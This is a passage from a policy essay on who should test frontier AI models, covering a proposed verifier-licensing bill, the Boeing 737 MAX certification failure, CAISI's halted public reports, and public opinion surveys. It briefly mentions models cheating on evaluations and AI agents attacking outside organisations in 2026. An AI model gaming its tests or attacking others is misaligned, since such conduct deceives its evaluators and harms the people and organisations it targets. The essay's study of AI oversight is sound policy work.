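If the same thing happened the next year, the chance over both years would be about 70%. The 70% figure assumes that a recheck always exposes a wrong verdict, which would require testers at least as good as the verifier's. At $1 million per audit, the rechecks would cost about $3 million a year, far less than AISI's annual budget.

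The bill would let the Under Secretary order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but a licensed verifier would carry it out. In a small market, that firm might be a competitor with a reason to find fault, or it might go easy on the first verifier because it expected its own work to be reviewed next. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having a separate auditor repeat the audit with the same access.

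The bill would make verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports some legal protection, because auditors might otherwise refuse the riskiest work, but it warns against leaving nobody liable. The developer would still be liable under the bill, but a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, and that risk would deter carelessness only to the extent that the government could recognise it.

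A recheck also depends on adequate records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made as events happen. The bill does require developers and verifiers to keep each report and its supporting materials for five years. This preserves the evidence a verifier collected, but it doesn't necessarily ensure that the developer recorded events in the first place.

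### Boeing's 737 MAX: delegation to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' own employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role when the company was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing.

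The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor, and false readings from that sensor set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

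An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had presented the software as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA had little reason to look at it closely. According to the inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been made more powerful, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had misled the FAA's training group about the software.

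The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report blamed both Boeing and the FAA. It found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

A licensed verifier would be in a better position than those employees. Boeing decided their pay and promotion, whereas a verifier has its own managers and can drop a client. Boeing's employees could also approve work in the FAA's name, while a verifier would give the government an opinion. The government would receive that opinion at the same time as the developer, so the developer would have no chance to soften it first. The Boeing case is therefore stronger evidence against self-certification than against private verification,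 and *Frontier AI Auditing* draws the same lesson.

But a separate firm could make the mistake the FAA made about MCAS. The FAA relied on an outdated description of the software when it decided which parts of the aircraft to check itself. A verifier that accepted a developer's description of a change as "minor" could overlook it in the same way, and so could the officials who read the verifier's report. To catch such a change, somebody outside the company has to understand the product well enough to ask about parts nobody has flagged.

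The FAA's own expertise also did not guarantee action. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation but kept the practice, probably because the FAA could not have replaced so many Boeing engineers.

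### When other industries use public testers

Stein and colleagues compare nine auditing regimes and conclude that a public body, or an auditor it appoints, should carry out critical audits, such as those where the risks are severe or the information is sensitive. They would give other audits to whoever has the staff and access to do them most efficiently. In the United States, for example, private firms test radio equipment because there are too many devices for a public agency to test and the possible harm is fairly low.

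By this rule, tests of whether a model could help build a weapon belong with a public body or its appointee. There are also few enough frontier developers for public staff to cope. Stein and colleagues measure this with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. They assume two developers with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5%, which gives

2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875,

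a high concentration by their standards.

They conclude that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public auditors, though the estimate depends heavily on which industry AI resembles. Scaled to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, there would be fewer than 30 public auditors if the government treated AI like company accounts, 100 to 200 if like medical devices, 600 to 900 if like aircraft, and 1,250 to 2,000 if like the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They call these figures rough and admit that an industry's size may not match its need for audits.

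Stein and colleagues also say that public bodies are heavily involved at every stage of American aviation regulation, and count about 1,800 public staff. Yet Boeing did much of the checking on the MAX itself, so a large public workforce evidently doesn't ensure that public employees check the part that matters. Auditors appointed by the government may be a better model for AI than either Boeing's arrangement or the FRONTIER Act's, because they can be private specialists whom the developer didn't choose.

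### What the government would still have to do

Anthropic has been circulating a rival bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. But the government would have to prove the danger in court to block a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

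Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law. Anthropic said it would revise wording that would have overridden some state laws. At the other extreme, Sexton proposes mandatory vetting before release, with a better-funded CAISI doing the job that both bills give to private firms.

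| Task | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Compulsory testing by CAISI | What government staff must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit verifiers | Under Secretary licenses them | Commerce registers them | No verifiers needed | Read test plans critically |
| Notice a bad one | Under Secretary can order a repeat assessment | No licence to revoke | Someone outside CAISI must check it | Run tests |
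| Settle disagreements | Under Secretary weighs the reports | A court decides whether to block a model | CAISI weighs its results against the developer's | Read tests, and run them in close cases |
| Use secret information | Verifiers would need clearances | Evaluators would need clearances | CAISI already tests in classified settings | Run tests, or supervise cleared contractors |
| Act in an emergency | Secretary can suspend a model at once | Government must go to court | Depends on the powers Congress adds | Run tests quickly |

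Much of the licensing requires only reading documents. Lawyers and accountants can check who owns a verifier and who pays it. But the Under Secretary must also find that "every element" of the applicant's plan is adequate, including its benchmarks, and someone would later have to notice when those benchmarks were no longer useful. The bill provides for panels of outside experts to advise on both decisions. With their help, a few officials who had recently worked with a testing team could probably make them. Anthropic's draft would remove the need for even this expertise, but it would also remove the government's best means of keeping out incompetent firms.

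Officials who only read verifiers' reports would have much more trouble recognising a bad verifier, because a careless report can look like a careful one. The verifier may have given the model too few tokens or missed its cheating, and neither mistake may be visible in the report. The government needs someone who can repeat part of the work. That could be an "auditor of auditors" or a small team at CAISI, as long as developers don't choose it and it can obtain the model.

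Most disagreements between a verifier and a developer would be about whether a proposed repair is good enough. Officials can often settle these by asking both sides for their evidence. Two competent testers may also get different results from the same model, just as METR got different results across its own runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. In that case, a third set of runs may help, but only if officials understand why the first two differ.

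The bill does not provide for sharing classified information with verifiers. The government could give some of their staff security clearances, as it does for defence contractors, but each additional firm would increase the risk of a leak. It could also run the most sensitive weapons tests itself and leave the rest to verifiers, as Stein and colleagues advise. Those tests are the clearest reason for the government to employ people who can run an evaluation from start to finish.

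In an emergency, a 72-hour referral would reach a Secretary who might have no one able to check it. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the finding needed for a final order, but only if the department has already published applicable methods. A Secretary who published no methods would therefore not have to produce an assessment. Congress could close this gap by requiring the department to publish methods and keep them current. The department would then need people who could apply those methods within the 45 days of a provisional order, and borrowing them from the verifier that had raised the alarm would be risky.

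## The halt to CAISI's public reports: trust and democratic legitimacy

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The instruction itself is not public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the pause was to last while officials carried out the new executive order on AI security, and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. CAISI could still test models, but people outside the government could no longer count on hearing what it found.

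Five weeks earlier, the administration had seemed to be moving the other way. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called CAISI's new testing agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation. In late 2024, under its old name, CAISI had published tests it ran jointly with AISI on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its later public assessments were mostly of Chinese models. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

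Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June to ask that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported the National Security Agency's role in testing, but argued that publishing findings helps American researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports. Khanna (2026) also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with developers, and requested answers by 1 September.

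### What has appeared since June

Publication has resumed only in part. CAISI released an assessment, dated 8 July, of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 23 July it published a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and updated it in August. On 24 November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the only item under "News and Updates" on the centre's page (NIST). An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the centre has stopped publishing its research.

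The centre has also put its name to a chemistry test published by Scale, and NIST has issued draft guidance on uplift studies, but these are tools for testing and neither assesses a new American model. The two July assessments include some American models' scores for comparison. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, Claude Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the possible milestones on ExploitBench, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2. These scores show that Mythos Preview is much better at writing attacks, but not what CAISI told Anthropic about it or whether Anthropic acted on the advice.

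The administration has been even less open about its rules for reviewing models. It finalised a voluntary framework on 1 August and had still not released the text by 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). The non-profit Protect Democracy had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. On 1 September it sued four government bodies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records lose their value within weeks, because new models are already going through the review.

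The government soon handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

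### The reasons for secrecy

The White House has argued that some tests may contain classified information. An official also told reporters that the government would not "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*).

Protecting classified information is a good reason to withhold some parts of a test. An attacker can learn what to try from a published task, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which unreleased model to steal from a high score. A short pause in June was also defensible, because several agencies were taking on new roles and might have issued conflicting verdicts, but the pause has lasted almost six months. Secrecy about the framework is harder to defend, because knowing which law the government relies on, or how a company can contest a decision, doesn't help anyone attack a computer.

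### Accuracy and answerability

Most of the case for government evaluators is about accuracy, but the argument from legitimacy would apply even if a private firm's tests were as accurate as the government's.

A frontier model can expose people to a risk they did not choose. Whoever decides whether the model is safe enough must settle which harms matter, how much risk is acceptable and whether a doubtful result should delay the release. These questions can't be settled by measurement, so the people exposed to the risk have a claim to a decision-maker who is accountable to them under public rules, and to reasons they can challenge.

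Political philosophers have defended each part of this argument. Robert Dahl's *After the Revolution?* (1970) discusses the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) holds that people are unfree when somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person treats them well. On Pettit's view, a developer that judged its own models wisely would still have too much power if nobody could contest its judgement, and so would an agency that applied secret criteria.

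Seth Lazar applies a similar idea to computing in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), arguing that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those with power over them are using it legitimately. That requires the powerful to explain their decisions to the public, including how they used computer systems to reach them. An explanation given only to the company under review would not be enough.

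Norman Daniels and James Sabin worked out the most practical version in a 1997 paper on American health insurers, which must decide what treatments to cover. They set four conditions. The insurer must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant. Patients must be able to challenge a decision and have it revised. Finally, someone must enforce the first three conditions. The American framework for AI models fails the first condition, and because it is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it meets the second or third.

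Daniels and Sabin were writing about private companies, which makes it harder to use legitimacy as an argument for state laboratories. A licensed private verifier with published rules and an appeals process would come closer to meeting their conditions than a ministry that tests in secret. Their argument supports having a public official make the decision more than it supports having public employees run the tests. But the official must understand the results well enough to defend the decision, because a minister who can only repeat a verifier's conclusion can't give reasons that anyone could usefully dispute.

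Voters need some idea of what a policy is before they can judge it. This weakens the argument that the halt was itself democratic because an elected administration ordered it and voters can punish that administration. The argument has some force, since governments keep many things secret with their voters' general consent, including most of what the National Security Agency does. But even members of Congress have had to ask what the policy is. In early August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration for an explanation of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

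A harder problem is that people in other countries, such as Kenya, may be exposed to the risks of an American model but have no vote in American elections. Published results help a little because other governments can use them, as European officials could use AISI's assessment of Mythos Preview.

### What people say they want

The most direct questions about testing come from a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults about their confidence in AI regulation, and it published the results in April 2025. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of 3,513 people in March 2025, and Ada Lovelace published another national poll that December. The questions below are shortened.

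| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes; 9% preferred faster development |
| Gallup and SCSP | Who should run safety tests? | Independent experts 72%; government 48%; each company 37% |
| Pew | How confident are you that the US government will regulate AI effectively? | 62% had little or no confidence |
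| Ada Lovelace and Turing | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% chose laws and regulation |
| Ada Lovelace and Turing | Should government or regulators be able to stop a product that risks serious harm? | 88% thought this important |
| Ada Lovelace, December | Do you support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers? | 89% yes |
| Ada Lovelace, December | Will government put its partnerships with big technology companies before the public interest? | 84% feared so |

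Large majorities in both countries want rules, but not necessarily tests run by civil servants. Respondents to the American survey preferred independent experts to the government by 24 percentage points. Chance can't explain the gap, since a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of under two points. The preference may be because most Americans, according to Pew, doubted that their government would regulate AI well. They were about as doubtful of the companies, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

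The gap is less damaging to government testing than it looks. The three answers about testing add up to 157%, so people could choose more than one. If 72% chose experts and 48% chose the government, at least

72 + 48 − 100 = 20%

chose both. Many respondents may have wanted experts to do the testing and the government to make sure that it happened. "Independent experts" is also vague. Some people may have had university scientists in mind, and others may have been happy with scientists at a public institute that politicians can't direct.

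The British questions in the table are about legal powers. They apply equally to a regulator that hires private testers and one with its own laboratory, so they can't settle who should do the testing. The fear that government will favour its commercial partners is a reason to keep testers independent of ministers, whoever employs them.

All these answers also date from before the halt and before AI agents attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. Those incidents could have increased demand for public testing, or reduced trust in it because one of them happened at AISI.

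Publishing results might not increase trust. In an experiment published in 2013, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues showed people in the Netherlands and South Korea different amounts of information about government decisions. Openness had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust, and a frank report on a model's weaknesses could well have the same effect. But the argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on increasing trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in the 2002 Reith Lectures that the aim should be to help people place trust in those who deserve it, which sometimes means giving them reasons to distrust.

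### A tester with interests of its own

A government that promotes an industry is not a neutral judge of it. According to NIST, the centre's tasks include working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. Critics saw the same motive in the centre's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* states that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In the same announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American AI "dominates".

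Eric Hartford, who develops open models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that NIST had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national threat, and pointed out that it had found no backdoor or spyware. The complaint about presentation is fair, but it does not show that the measurements were wrong. DeepSeek's models were free to download, so a sceptic could repeat many of the tests. Politicians can also exaggerate a sound result, but the exaggeration is easier to spot when the result is public.

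CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 shows how detail helps readers judge possible bias. The testers used Z.ai's recommended settings and its prompt for mathematics questions, without which scores would have been 5–10% lower. They reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check their setup. They found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but disputed Z.ai's claim that it ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. Readers who suspect CAISI of favouring American companies can examine each of these choices, but they could not do the same for a secret review of an American model.

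Choosing what to test is also a political decision. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna complains that the centre has stopped publishing on this, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section about it. People can reasonably disagree about whether a safety institute should test for propaganda, but a government that orders such tests and then drops them from its reports should tell the public why.

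The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job of director after four days, and Chris Fall, who took over, resigned in July. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, according to ABC News. Both could be right, because the centre could gain power and lose independence at the same time.

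The Pentagon also stopped publicly releasing reports from its independent weapons testing office in August 2026, as Defense News reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Congress had put the office in charge of live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured vehicle. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has documented cases in which the office's reports were effective. Even a skilled government tester with decades of work behind it can therefore lose the ability to publish its findings.

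### When people mistake a result for a guarantee

Publishing results is also risky, because people may take a good result as proof that a model is safe. CAISI's private test of safeguards against cyber misuse contains 30 requests. If a model refused all 30, testers could be 95% confident only that it would comply with fewer than about 10% of similar requests. A headline such as "Model passes government safety test" would omit this uncertainty.

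Car crash tests suggest a way to reduce the problem. The US government measures how a collision would affect a car's occupants and publishes ratings that buyers can compare. A government that publishes a comparison promises less than one that issues a certificate. Testers can also state their conditions beside the score, as CAISI did when it warned that anyone running GLM-5.2 on their own computer could remove its safeguards.

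Secrecy can also create false reassurance. If people know that the government reviews new models but can't see the findings, they may assume that any model on sale has passed. When Anthropic said that the government had approved Fable 5's release, outsiders had no published decision to check.

### What could be published safely

CAISI can judge each piece of information by whether publishing it would let an attacker do something new. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a model that is already on sale, so publishing the government's score tells an attacker very little. CAISI has also shown that it can report the results of private tests without revealing the questions. It described the biology questions for GLM-5.2 only as "select sensitive biological queries" and said how often the model answered them.

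| Information | Risk from publishing it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the review, legal basis, participants, means of appeal | Almost none | Publish before applying the rules |
| Scores on public tests, with settings and computing budget | Small once the model is on sale | Publish at release |
| Scores on secret tests | Small if the questions stay secret | Publish with a general description |
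| A way past a model's safeguards | High until the developer repairs it | Publish the severity at once and the method after the repair, if at all |
| Weapons-related tasks and the model's answers | High | Show only to people with clearance |
| The exact score that triggers restrictions | Developers could aim just below it | Keep secret, but publish who sets it and how often they review it |

The testers can also combine results on one scale, so readers can see how far apart two models are without seeing the secret tasks. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

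Evaluators can't always wait for a flaw to be fixed before publishing details of it, because a developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. CAISI and AISI handled this sensibly for Kimi K3. They reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from developing attacks, and that it completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps through a simulated network, but they didn't publish instructions for misuse (NIST). The first version of their report came out four days before the date by which the developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights, which gave defenders a little notice.

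Delaying a report protects secrets but also makes it out of date. At the pace METR has measured, models' time horizons roughly triple in six months. A report held back that long would still let the public judge how officials had acted, but it would be a poor warning about current models.

Somebody outside the agency needs to see the parts that must stay secret. AISI already writes its methods and a draft report before a model arrives. A government could give documents like these to a parliamentary auditor before testing begins, and the auditor could later check whether officials had dropped an inconvenient test. Legislators with security clearance could read the full results. Neither arrangement would satisfy Lazar's demand for reasons that the public can examine, but both would make it harder for officials to use a genuine need for secrecy as an excuse to hide a politically awkward finding.

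The executive branch should not decide alone what to withhold. Congress could require a public summary of every completed review within, say, 30 days of a model's release, unless a named official gave written reasons for an exception and an inspector general agreed. A serious drawback is that developers might respond by giving CAISI less access, since its agreements are voluntary and a bad report could lose them customers. If developers withdrew because of publication, Congress would have to make access compulsory or choose between secret tests of many models and public tests of fewer.
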